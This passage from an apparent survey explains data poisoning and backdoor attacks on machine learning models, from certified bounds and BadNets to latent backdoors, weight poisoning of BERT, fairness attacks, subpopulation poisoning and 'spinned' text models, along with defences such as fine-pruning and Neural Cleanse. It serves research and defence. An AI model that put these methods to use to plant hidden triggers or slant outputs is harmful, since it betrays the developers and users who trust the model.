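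The attacks were less effective on image data. One raised the error rate from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish but had little effect on handwritten digits.

The experiment gave the attacker the clean training data, the training method and even the test data, which a spammer would rarely have. Koh and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that need not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person might have noticed them. But at a service that receives millions of messages, nobody reads most of the training data.

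### What a certified bound promises

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do, including attacks nobody had invented. They did this because a defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. The limit applies to a particular dataset, outlier filter and amount of poison.

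Their argument starts from how training works. Each example has a loss, a number that is never negative and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on all the data, poisoned examples included, so this total can't be higher than the total for any other model on the same data. The owner can therefore pick some other model as a yardstick before any attack takes place and work out the worst total an attacker could give it:

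bound = *L* + *εW*

Here *L* is the yardstick model's average loss on the clean data, *ε* is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, and *W* is the yardstick's largest loss on any example that can pass the outlier filter. Because no loss is negative, the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed this bound either. If *L* is 0.05, *W* is 1 and *ε* is 3%, the bound is 0.08. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss that is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so in this case the model gets at most 8% of the clean examples wrong. They searched for the yardstick that gave the lowest bound.

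The formula also shows why removing outliers matters, even though attackers can get past the filters. Without a filter, both *W* and the possible damage are unlimited.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an ideal outlier filter, which measures distance from the true average of each class. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, they could certify an error rate of at most 7% for the handwritten digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. They could not give a similar guarantee for the film reviews, where an attack with 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Koh and colleagues raised it to 29% a year later. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many ways to construct poison.

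In practice, the owner has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets with 5% poison or less. With 30%, the attacker could shift the averages, and the error rate for the digits reached 40%.

The bound assumes that there is enough data for the model to do about as well on new examples as on the clean training data, and that removing outliers doesn't change the clean data much. The owner also needs a clean dataset to calculate it. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use. The bound also limits only the average error rate, so a filter could satisfy it and still block the one bid that an attacker wanted to stop.

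The proof also requires a convex loss, which roughly means that training can always find the best possible model. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so their training can settle on a model that is far from the best, and an attacker might steer it towards one.

Later researchers avoided this problem by changing how the owner trains. In partition aggregation, the owner divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Suppose 25 models vote 18 to 7 that an email is good. Each record affects only one model, so five poisoned records can change at most five votes, which would still leave a majority of 13 to 12. This guarantee covers individual decisions as well as averages, and it works for neural networks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines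 the method by letting the parts overlap in a controlled way. However, each model is trained on less data and is usually less accurate.

Neither kind of guarantee covers the large language models of 2025 and 2026 as developers normally train them. They are neural networks, so the 2017 bound doesn't apply. The voting guarantee requires training many models on separate parts of the data, which a developer who can afford to train only one large model can't do. Even for a small spam filter, a limit of five poisoned records is low when an attacker with 100 accounts can file 300 false reports.

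## Tampered pre-trained models and transfer learning, 2017 to 2021

Data validation covers only the data that an owner collects. An owner who downloads a pre-trained model rarely has the data behind it or the computing resources to repeat the training. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports, for example, that Google's image classifier InceptionV3 took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors with about 1.28 million labelled pictures. The owner therefore has to trust the supplier, and in 2017 researchers began to test what happens when that trust is misplaced.

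### Why a reused model keeps its faults

A neural network for images consists of layers of neurons, units that each compute a number from the previous layer's output. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes. The numbers a layer computes for a picture are called features. The last layer uses the features from the layer before it to assign the picture to a class, such as "stop sign" or a person's name.

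Edges and shapes are useful for almost any image task, so a developer can copy every layer of an existing network except the last, add a new last layer with one output for each new class, and train it on a small dataset. The copied layers are usually frozen, so training doesn't change their weights. Wang and colleagues reused a public face recognition model to recognise 65 other people. With only ten photos of each person, the new model was right 93% of the time. The same network trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

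Frozen layers still detect whatever else the supplier trained them to detect. Suppose one neuron in the last frozen layer outputs 0 for every ordinary picture and 10 for any picture that contains a yellow square. The developer's pictures have no yellow squares, so the neuron outputs 0 throughout training, and its connections to the new classes keep their random starting values. If its connection to the class "warning sign" starts at 0.3, a yellow square will later add 3 to the score for that class, which may be enough to change the answer. Tests on ordinary pictures won't reveal the problem, because the neuron adds nothing to their scores.

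### From U.S. road signs to Swedish ones

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort U.S. road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and added training pictures with a false label and a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. One version classified over 90% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on signs without the trigger was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered network. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

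Gu and colleagues then acted as a developer who downloads a tampered U.S. network and adapts it to recognise Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. They did the same with an untampered U.S. network for comparison. In this test, the attacker aimed to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one.

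They also tried to strengthen the attack. In the last convolutional layer of the tampered network, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. They multiplied the weights leading into these neurons to make their output larger, as if the neuron in the earlier example output 100 for a yellow square instead of 10. The table shows the accuracy of each Swedish network.

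| U.S. network it came from | Clean Swedish signs | Swedish signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Tampered, not strengthened | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Tampered, weights × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Tampered, weights × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Tampered, weights × 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% |
| Tampered, weights × 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Tampered, weights × 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% |
| Tampered, weights × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

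Before it was strengthened, the trigger lowered accuracy by 13 points in the tampered network and by less than 3 in the untampered one. The tampered network was slightly more accurate on clean signs, so a developer who compared the two would have picked it. With the weights multiplied by 20, its accuracy fell 25 points below the untampered network's on triggered signs, but also 4 points below on clean signs. If an attacker strengthened the trigger much further, developers might reject the network because of its poor accuracy on clean signs.

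The backdoor was much weaker after the transfer. A U.S. network trained to give random wrong answers on signs with the trigger got only 1.3% of those signs right, whereas the Swedish network still got most triggered signs right when its backdoor had not been strengthened.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how easily an attacker could get a tampered model to developers. The most popular source at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, offered 39 models through a wiki that an attacker could edit. Many listings gave a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does, but 22 had none. The hash for one popular model did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch. The researchers attributed it to an update that the model's author forgot to record. They recommended that model repositories require digital signatures.

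### Attacks through an untampered public model

Reuse can create a weakness even if the supplier is honest. Wang and colleagues attacked customised models by studying the public models they came from. Their attacker can download the public model but can't see inside the customised one. To make a face recognition system mistake one person for another, the attacker makes small changes to a photo of the first person until its features resemble those of the second:

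minimise *D*(*T*(*x′*), *T*(*y*)), while keeping *d*(*x′*, *x*) < *P*

Here *x* is the original photo, *x′* the altered one and *y* a photo of the target. *T* gives a photo's features at the last frozen layer, *D* measures how far apart two sets of features are, and *d* measures how visible the changes are, which must stay within the limit *P*. Because the customised model has the same frozen layers, it computes the same features. If the features of *x′* and *y* matched perfectly, the later layers would give both photos the same output, however the developer had trained them.

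This is an evasion attack, and its success depended heavily on how many layers the developer had frozen.

| Task | Layers frozen | Model gives the attacker's chosen answer | Model gives any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

An attacker may not know which public model a developer customised, but there are few to choose from, and Wang and colleagues found a way to test each one. The attacker constructs a picture whose features in one public model are all close to zero, then submits it to the customised model. The last layer of the customised model multiplies the features by weights and adds a fixed number for each class. If the customised model came from that public model, the scores consist almost entirely of these fixed numbers and are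 nearly equal for all classes. Otherwise the scores differ widely. The test identified the right public model for all seven customised models in the trial, each of which had only its last layer retrained.

The researchers then followed the tutorials that Google, Microsoft and the PyTorch project offered to developers. When they retrained only the last layer, the attack produced the chosen answer in 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0% of cases respectively. The best defence they tested was retraining the customised model to move its features away from the public model's. In face recognition, this reduced the attacker's success from 92.6% to 30.9% and the model's accuracy from 98.6% to 95.7%. The defence did little to prevent wrong answers in general, which the attack still caused in 91% of cases.

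Later work reduced what the attacker needs. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* describes an attack that requires only the public model. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes one that uses the victim's feature layers but no information about its classes. That attack lowered an image classifier's accuracy by more than 40%.

### Backdoors for a class that does not yet exist

A supplier who wants to impersonate a particular employee can't attach a trigger to that employee's label in a public model of celebrity faces, because the model has no class for the employee. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) attached the trigger to features instead. They call the result a latent backdoor because it does nothing until someone adds the missing class.

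The attacker first collects photos of the employee and temporarily adds a class for them to the public model. The next step is to compute a small square pattern that, when added to any picture, makes its features resemble the employee's. The attacker then retrains the network to bring the features closer still, by minimising

ordinary classification loss + *λ* × (distance between the triggered picture's features and the employee's)

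The first term keeps the model accurate, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer, which removes the employee's class, and publishes the model with advice on which layers to freeze. When the employer trains a staff recognition system from this model using only clean photos, the new last layer learns to associate these features with the employee, which completes the backdoor.

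Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, with a trigger that covered 4% of the image. They gave the attacker between 3 and 50 images of the target and then repeated the test with only one image.

| Task | Attack success, several images | Attack success, one image | Accuracy from a clean model | Accuracy from the tampered model, several images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
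| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

Yao and colleagues call the accuracy of the two sets of models comparable, but for faces the tampered model made about three times as many mistakes. A developer might not notice, because few would build a second system from a clean model to compare.

In these tests, the attacker's images of the target came from the same source as the victim's training data, so the researchers repeated them with images an attacker could realistically get. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone photos of stop signs and 90.8% of the time with irises cropped from photos found online. For politicians, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with low-resolution portraits from Google, although the victim had trained on high-resolution video. An attacker who doesn't know which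 politician will become president can plant several backdoors at once, but the success rate fell to about 60% with nine targets.

The attack fails if the victim never adds the target's class. The trigger must be a computed pattern, since random patterns worked less than 20% of the time. The victim must also leave the tampered layers frozen, so the attacker's published advice about which layers to freeze matters.

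### Training a backdoor against the expected fine-tuning

Developers who reuse language models often fine-tune all the weights, so an attacker can't count on frozen layers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig designed a backdoor for this case in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They report that *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018) created a backdoor for only a single input, and that the earlier latent backdoor relied on parts of the model staying unchanged.

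The attacker has to choose weights *θ* so that the backdoor works after the victim's fine-tuning, which means minimising

*A*(FT(*θ*))

FT(*θ*) is the model after fine-tuning. *A* is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants on texts that contain the trigger. The fine-tuned model must also perform its normal task about as well as an untampered one, or the victim may become suspicious.

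Because the attacker doesn't control the fine-tuning, Kurita and colleagues estimated the effect of its first step. Let *V* be the victim's loss on the intended task. A gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and each step of fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance *η* against the gradient of *V*. This changes the attacker's loss by approximately

−*η* (∇*A* · ∇*V*)

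The product in brackets is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones. If *η* is 0.01 and the product is −20, the attacker's loss rises by 0.2, so the victim has begun to erase the backdoor. If the product is +20, the loss falls by 0.2, and the victim's training strengthens the backdoor. The attacker therefore trains the model to minimise

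*A*(*θ*) + *λ* max(0, −∇*A* · ∇*V*)

The second term penalises weights where the two kinds of training conflict, and is zero otherwise. An attacker without the victim's data can estimate *V* from a public dataset for a similar task.

Kurita and colleagues added a step that changes the trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it. Before the poisoned training, the attacker replaces this embedding with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the desired answer, such as words of praise if the aim is to make the model classify reviews as positive. If the trigger is a rare word, it will hardly ever appear in the victim's data, so fine-tuning will barely change the new embedding.

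They tested the full method on BERT, Google's language model, which they fine-tuned for three tasks. The attacker wanted the model to classify negative reviews as positive, toxic posts as harmless and spam as legitimate. Performance means accuracy for reviews and F1, which combines precision and recall, for toxic posts and spam.

| Task | Attacker's data | Attack success rate | Performance, with the honest model's in brackets |
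|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The victim's own | 100% | 92.3 (92.9) |
| Film reviews | Other film reviews | 100% | 92.2 (92.9) |
| Toxic posts | The victim's own | 100% | 79.3 (80.2) |
| Toxic posts | Another toxicity dataset | 96.7% | 80.7 (80.2) |
| Spam | The victim's own | 57.8% | 98.8 (99.0) |
| Spam | Another spam dataset | 60.5% | 68.8 (99.0) |

Planning for the fine-tuning made a large difference in some cases. An attacker who had only other film reviews and simply trained on poisoned examples succeeded 14.5% of the time and cut accuracy to 83.1%. Spam was harder to disguise, even with 30 trigger words in each email. The researchers suggest that this was because the spam in their dataset was too obvious, repeatedly mentioning drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. An attacker using a different spam dataset also damaged the filter so badly that its owner would surely have noticed.

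In another test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies. The fine-tuned model classified every negative review that contained one of the names as positive, and its accuracy on clean reviews was 92%. A company could use such a model to make opinions of its products look better than they are.

### Pruning neurons and reconstructing triggers

One early defence, pruning, relied on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that clean inputs don't use. The owner runs clean examples through the network, records how active each neuron is, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean examples has fallen too far. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried this on the last convolutional layer of three backdoored networks and allowed accuracy to fall by about 4 points. The attack success rate fell from 99% to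 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The defence had to remove roughly 70% to 80% of the layer's neurons before the backdoor stopped working.

Liu and colleagues then showed that an attacker who expects their pruning defence can defeat it by training the network so that the trigger activates the same neurons as clean inputs. The owner can't remove these neurons without losing accuracy. The researchers therefore added fine-tuning on clean data after the pruning, a combination they call fine-pruning. Fine-tuning alone gave little protection against a sophisticated attacker. If a neuron outputs 0 on all the clean data, fine-tuning has no effect on the weights that lead into it, so a backdoor there survives. Pruning removes these inactive neurons, and fine-tuning can then alter the ones that clean inputs and the trigger share. In the best cases,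 fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%.

Another approach tries to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), by much the same group as the latent backdoor study, proposed testing each class in a model separately. For each one, the owner computes the smallest change that would make the model put every input in that class. In a face recognition system, making the model identify every photo as one particular employee might require changing a third of the pixels for most employees. If a patch covering 4% of the pixels is enough for one employee, that class probably has a backdoor, and the patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

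None of these three defences worked well against latent backdoors. Neural Cleanse can't test the public model for the target class, because that model doesn't include it. When Yao and colleagues ran it on the customised face model, it produced a pattern very different from the real trigger. They think this is because it works backwards from the final output, while the attacker had altered features in an earlier layer. Fine-pruning began to weaken the backdoor after removing a quarter of the neurons, but accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. Blurring every picture before classification also disrupted the trigger, but blurring enough to get the attack success rate below 20% reduced accuracy to less than 65%.

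To detect backdoors in text models, Kurita and colleagues suggested inserting each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and counting how often it changes the model's answer. A rare word that nearly always changes the answer is suspicious. The triggers stood out in the models for reviews and toxic posts, but less so in the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker. Testing words one at a time could also miss a trigger made of several words.

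### When fine-tuning every layer removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning more layers than the supplier advised was the one defence Yao and colleagues found that stopped their attack. They had planted the latent backdoor at layer 14 of 16. When they fine-tuned any earlier layer, the attack success rate fell to 0%.

The backdoor depended on triggered pictures having features that matched the target's. Fine-tuning an earlier layer changes both sets of features. Because the victim's data includes photos of the target but no triggered pictures, training keeps the model able to recognise the target without keeping the triggered pictures' features close to the target's. Many early backdoors in image networks had this weakness because their designers assumed that most layers would stay frozen.

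Fine-tuning every layer requires more data than many developers have. In experiments by Wang and colleagues with 90 training photos of each person, the face model reached 76% accuracy when every layer was fine-tuned and 99% when only the last layer was. With 50 photos of each person, unfreezing just two more layers reduced accuracy to 19%.

Fine-tuning also has to change the weights enough to stop an attack. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of one model by following the PyTorch tutorial, and their attack still produced the chosen answer 87.4% of the time. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was so low that the model probably stayed very close to the public one. A backdoor in BERT also survived when Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights. A higher learning rate and smaller batches of data reduced the attack success rate on film reviews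 from 100% to 63%, but also made a model without the backdoor about 2 points less accurate. Fine-tuning in larger steps weakens such a backdoor but can't be relied on to remove it. From 2023, researchers found the same problem in much larger language models.

### When both the encoder and the data may be poisoned

Most of this research assumed that the attacker had corrupted either the pre-trained model or the developer's data, and that the developer knew which. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied developers who can trust neither in *Secure Transfer Learning*. The developer downloads an encoder (the part of an image model that produces features) and collects training pictures from outside sources. An attacker might have poisoned the encoder, the pictures, or both with the same trigger. If both are poisoned, cleaning only one may leave the backdoor working.

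The developer in this study has no separate set of clean pictures and only enough computing power to train the last few layers. These limits rule out many older defences. For example, fine-tuning to remove a backdoor and reconstructing its trigger both need clean data, and other methods require training the whole network.

Methods that look for poisoned pictures in the training data also did badly. Many rely on such pictures having unusual features, which they often do when the whole network is trained on them. A frozen encoder doesn't adapt to the poisoned pictures, so their features resemble those of clean ones. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these methods on data in which 20% of the pictures in the target class were poisoned. With a small visible trigger, the attack succeeded 92% of the time without any defence and 59% of the time with the best method. With a trigger blended into the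 picture, the best method cut the success rate from 89% to 39% but also discarded 37% of the clean pictures.

The researchers' own defence, T-Core, starts from the clean data instead. It selects a few pictures in each class to trust by checking whether they keep similar neighbours from one layer to the next. It uses these to find more clean pictures, and then to identify which parts of the encoder are safe to keep. Training starts with this trusted core and gradually adds more pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core and 14 earlier defences against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, and report that T-Core was the most effective. All the tests used image classifiers, and an attacker who got poisoned pictures into the small initial set would corrupt everything built on it.

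## Bias as an attacker's goal, 2019 to 2022

One backdoored classifier rated every review that named any of five technology companies as positive but remained accurate on other reviews. Around 2020, several research groups began to study attackers who want this kind of selective bias, usually in a model that stays fairly accurate overall but treats one group of people worse than another.

### Accidental and deliberate bias

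A model can become biased without an attacker. If a bank's staff spent years refusing good applicants from one district, a model trained on their decisions will learn to refuse such applicants too. People who label photographs may make more mistakes with some skin colours than with others. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has little data on the kinds of people it used to turn away.

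Deliberate bias can do the same harm as unintended bias, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart by examining the model. Access logs or a history of changes to the data are more likely to provide evidence of intent.

Several kinds of people might want to bias a model. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an adversary could make a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it. A company could do the same to a competitor. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) gives the example of an insider attack, in which a developer of a tool that predicts reoffending selects training data to disadvantage a certain group.

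The owner of a system may also want it to discriminate. A lender that wants to avoid some customers, but can't legally say so, could corrupt its own training data and blame the algorithm. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that this manipulation is easy to hide because it resembles historical discrimination.

### Measuring unequal treatment

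Researchers use several measures of fairness between groups, and they can disagree. Let *A* be an applicant's group (0 or 1), *Ŷ* the model's decision and *Y* the correct decision, where 1 means approval. Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1)

Equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, takes the correct decision into account:

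*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among applicants who deserve approval, and the same approval rate among those who don't. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other can afford a loan, a model that makes no mistakes satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, because it approves the two groups at different rates.

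Suppose a bank has 1,000 training records for each of two groups, and 60% of the applicants in each group were approved. An attacker changes 150 approvals in the second group to refusals, choosing the approved people with the lowest incomes so that the model can easily learn the pattern. The table shows the results for a model that learns the altered records perfectly.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
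|---|---|---|---|
| Approved before the attack | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Approved after the attack | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Decisions that match the original records | 100% | 85% | 92.5% |
| Decisions that match the altered records | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Developers often measure accuracy on records they set aside from the same dataset. If the attacker altered the data before the developer set those records aside, the test contains the same false refusals and the model appears perfect. A test against the original records would show that 7.5% of decisions are wrong, but the bank might accept that error rate in a lending model. If the second group were smaller, with only 100 of the 2,000 records, and the attacker changed 15 of them, only 0.75% of decisions would be wrong.

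Some fairness measures also depend on the records. Judged by the original records, the model approves 100% of deserving applicants in the first group and only 75% in the second (450 out of 600), but judged by the altered ones, it satisfies equalised odds exactly. Demographic parity doesn't use the correct decisions, so the 15-point gap appears with either set of records, but such a gap could also reflect a real difference between the applicants.

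### Attacks that widen the gap

Solans and colleagues framed the attacker's task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker adds a record with features *x* and label *y* to the training data, and the victim then trains on everything. If *θ*(*x*) stands for the weights that this training produces, the attacker wants to

maximise *L*(*θ*(*x*)), where *θ*(*x*) minimises the training loss on the clean data plus (*x*, *y*)

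The attacker measures *L* on a separate set of clean records:

*L* = (total loss on the disadvantaged group, all labelled "approve") + *λ* × (total loss on the advantaged group, all labelled "refuse")

These labels are the opposite of what the attacker wants, because a high loss means the model disagrees with the labels. Maximising *L* therefore pushes the model to refuse the disadvantaged group and approve the advantaged one. The factor *λ*, the size of the disadvantaged group divided by the size of the advantaged one, gives the groups equal weight.

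To find a good *x*, the attacker starts with a real record, reverses its label, and calculates how a small change to each feature would alter the trained weights and therefore *L*. The attacker changes the features in the direction that raises *L*, keeping them within the range found in real data, and repeats this until *L* stops rising. The attacker reverses the label because a record that the model already classifies correctly may have almost no effect on training, which would leave no direction to follow.

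Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, used to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The poisoned models were less fair and, to a lesser degree, less accurate than models trained on clean data. They were more likely to wrongly deny the favourable prediction to disadvantaged people and to wrongly give it to advantaged people. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness.

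The attack also worked when the attacker did not know the victim's model or training data and designed the poison using a substitute model trained on similar data. Above about 20% poison, however, this version became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy so much that the owner would probably notice. Poison designed for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, also worked well against some other kinds of model but had less effect on decision trees.

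Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two more attacks. Their influence attack maximises

classification loss + *λ* × (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*) *dᵢ*

For each of *N* people, *zᵢ* is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other, and *z̄* is the average of these values. The person's distance from the model's decision boundary is *dᵢ*, which is positive on the favourable side. The sum is the covariance between group and outcome, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If two advantaged people have distances of 2 and 1 and two disadvantaged people have distances of −1 and −2, the covariance is 0.75. If each group had one person at 1 and one at −1, it would be zero. A larger *λ* makes the attack concentrate more on unfairness and less on accuracy.

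The anchoring attack needs no such calculation. The attacker picks an advantaged person with an unfavourable label and adds records with the same group, nearly the same features and the favourable label. The attacker also picks a disadvantaged person with a favourable label and adds similar records with the unfavourable label. These records move the decision boundary past the targets and people like them. One version picks targets at random, and another picks those with the largest number of similar neighbours so that each set of poisoned records affects more people.

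The researchers tested both attacks on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a survey of drug use, treating gender as the sensitive attribute. The poisoned records had to pass an outlier filter. The influence attack increased unfairness the most. Anchoring was faster and more subtle, and in most cases it reduced fairness more than the objective Solans and colleagues had proposed.

However, the tests used large amounts of poisoned data. Some used one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, and others used equal numbers of each. An outsider could hardly add that many records to a bank's loan data, but an insider could. A group could also add that many to a small online survey by flooding it with responses.

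### Why a fairness constraint can help the attacker

A developer concerned about bias can require the model to satisfy a fairness measure during training. Chang and colleagues tested whether this makes a model easier to poison. They used equalised odds and allowed a gap of at most *δ* between the groups' error rates on the training data. In their more restricted attack, the attacker can only choose which genuine records to add and can't change their labels. A clerk who decides which case files go into a dataset could do this.

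The table shows their results for COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute and one added record for every ten clean ones. The gap is the larger of the two differences in error rate between the groups, measured on clean test data.

| Largest gap allowed in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Gap, no attack | Gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
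| 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The constraint reduced the gap as intended when there was no attack, but under attack the models with the strictest constraints became the least accurate and the least fair.

This happens because equalised odds gives a small group's error rates as much weight as a large group's. The smallest subgroup, members of the smaller racial group with the less common label, made up about 7% of the clean training data, or roughly 150 people. The attacker added about 210 records, most of them in this subgroup, and so could outnumber its genuine members. An unconstrained model got nearly all the added records wrong and lost little accuracy elsewhere. A constrained model can't do this, because those errors widen the gap in error rates between groups, so it evens out the rates by becoming less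 accurate for everyone else.

The COMPAS results probably overstate the danger. The researchers removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify, which raised accuracy from about 67% to 94%, and then let the attacker choose from the removed records. They removed only 10% from Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the same attack reduced accuracy by less than 3 points, even under the strictest constraint. An attacker who could also change labels did more harm. With a permitted gap of 0.01, accuracy on Adult fell from 93.8% to 80.9%, about what a model would score by predicting the more common answer for everyone.

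These results show that a model can meet a fairness limit on its training data and still violate it badly on other people. More generally, someone who controls what an auditor examines can make a biased model look fair. The results are not a reason to stop correcting for bias, since most models are never attacked and the constraint helped when the data were clean.

### Poisoning a single subgroup

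The attacks described so far involve two broad groups. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who want a model to fail for one small group and work normally for everyone else. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, because the model fails on ordinary inputs from the chosen group. The attacker needs data similar to the victim's training data but doesn't have to see that data.

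The attacker first chooses a subgroup, either by features such as age and race or by using a clustering program to group similar examples. The attacker then takes examples from the subgroup, mislabels them and gets them into the training data. The amount of poison depends on the size of the subgroup, not of the dataset, so at a rate of 1 the attacker adds one false record for every genuine member.

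The table shows results at that rate for subgroups found by clustering. The third column gives the average accuracy loss in the five worst-affected subgroups out of about 100, and the last column gives the average loss for everyone else.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Loss in the subgroup | Loss for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photos of objects and animals | 86.3% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
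| Recognising gender from faces | 96.3% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Predicting income (Adult) | 83.7% | 34.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Classifying film reviews | 91.3% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

In the most vulnerable subgroup of faces, 29 false records in a training set of about 7,000 raised the error rate by 50 percentage points. An attacker targeting a particular group can't always do as much damage, because the attack is less effective against some subgroups. On the Adult dataset, adding two false records for each genuine one reduced the model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. The figures are rough because the subgroups in this test had between 10 and 100 members, and in a subgroup of 40, one person's result changes the accuracy by 2.5 points.

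Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no automatic defence can always stop the attack if a model bases its predictions for each subgroup only on that subgroup's records. If 10,000 records fall into 100 subgroups, at least one subgroup has no more than 100 records. An attacker who adds 100 false records to that subgroup can match or outnumber the true ones, and nothing in the data shows which are which. Real models share information between subgroups, so the proof doesn't fully apply to them.

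Existing defences gave mixed results on the face data. One defence, TRIM, trains a model, discards the records it fits worst and trains again. TRIM removed all the damage in one subgroup, where accuracy had fallen by 48 points, but in another the damage grew from 24 to 26 points. Once the false records dominate a subgroup, the true ones fit worst and TRIM discards them. Another defence found all the poison but also discarded a quarter of the training data, and the damage to the subgroup fell only from 22 to 19 points.

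### Models that slant their text

A classifier that favours a company has to give wrong answers, such as calling a bad review good, but a model that writes text can be more subtle because an article has many acceptable summaries, some more favourable to the company than others. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed how to train a model that writes normally until a chosen name appears and then slants its text. They call such models "spinned", a form borrowed from public relations.

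An attacker could fine-tune a model on slanted writing, but there may be none about a new product or a little-known politician. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoid this problem by guiding the training with a second model, such as one that rates text as positive or negative. The writing model is trained to do its normal task well and, whenever the name of the product or politician appears, to produce text that the second model rates the way the attacker wants.

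The writing model gives every possible next word a probability, but the rating model takes actual words as input, and choosing a word breaks the chain of calculations that training needs. The attack therefore gives the rating model a "pseudo-word", which is the average of that model's embeddings of all the words, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an article supports calling a company's sales either "steady" or "flat", and the writing model gives each word 50%. The pseudo-word is then halfway between the embeddings of the two words. If the rating model gives "steady" a better rating, training might raise that word's probability to 80%. The writing model also keeps training on its normal task, so words that don't suit the article stay unlikely.

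The attack raised scores on the attacker's objective by 20% to 30%, and the models kept most of their performance on standard tests. Those tests count the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, so they don't measure slant. The slant could pass to models that other people built from a spinned model, which would also make this a transfer-learning attack.

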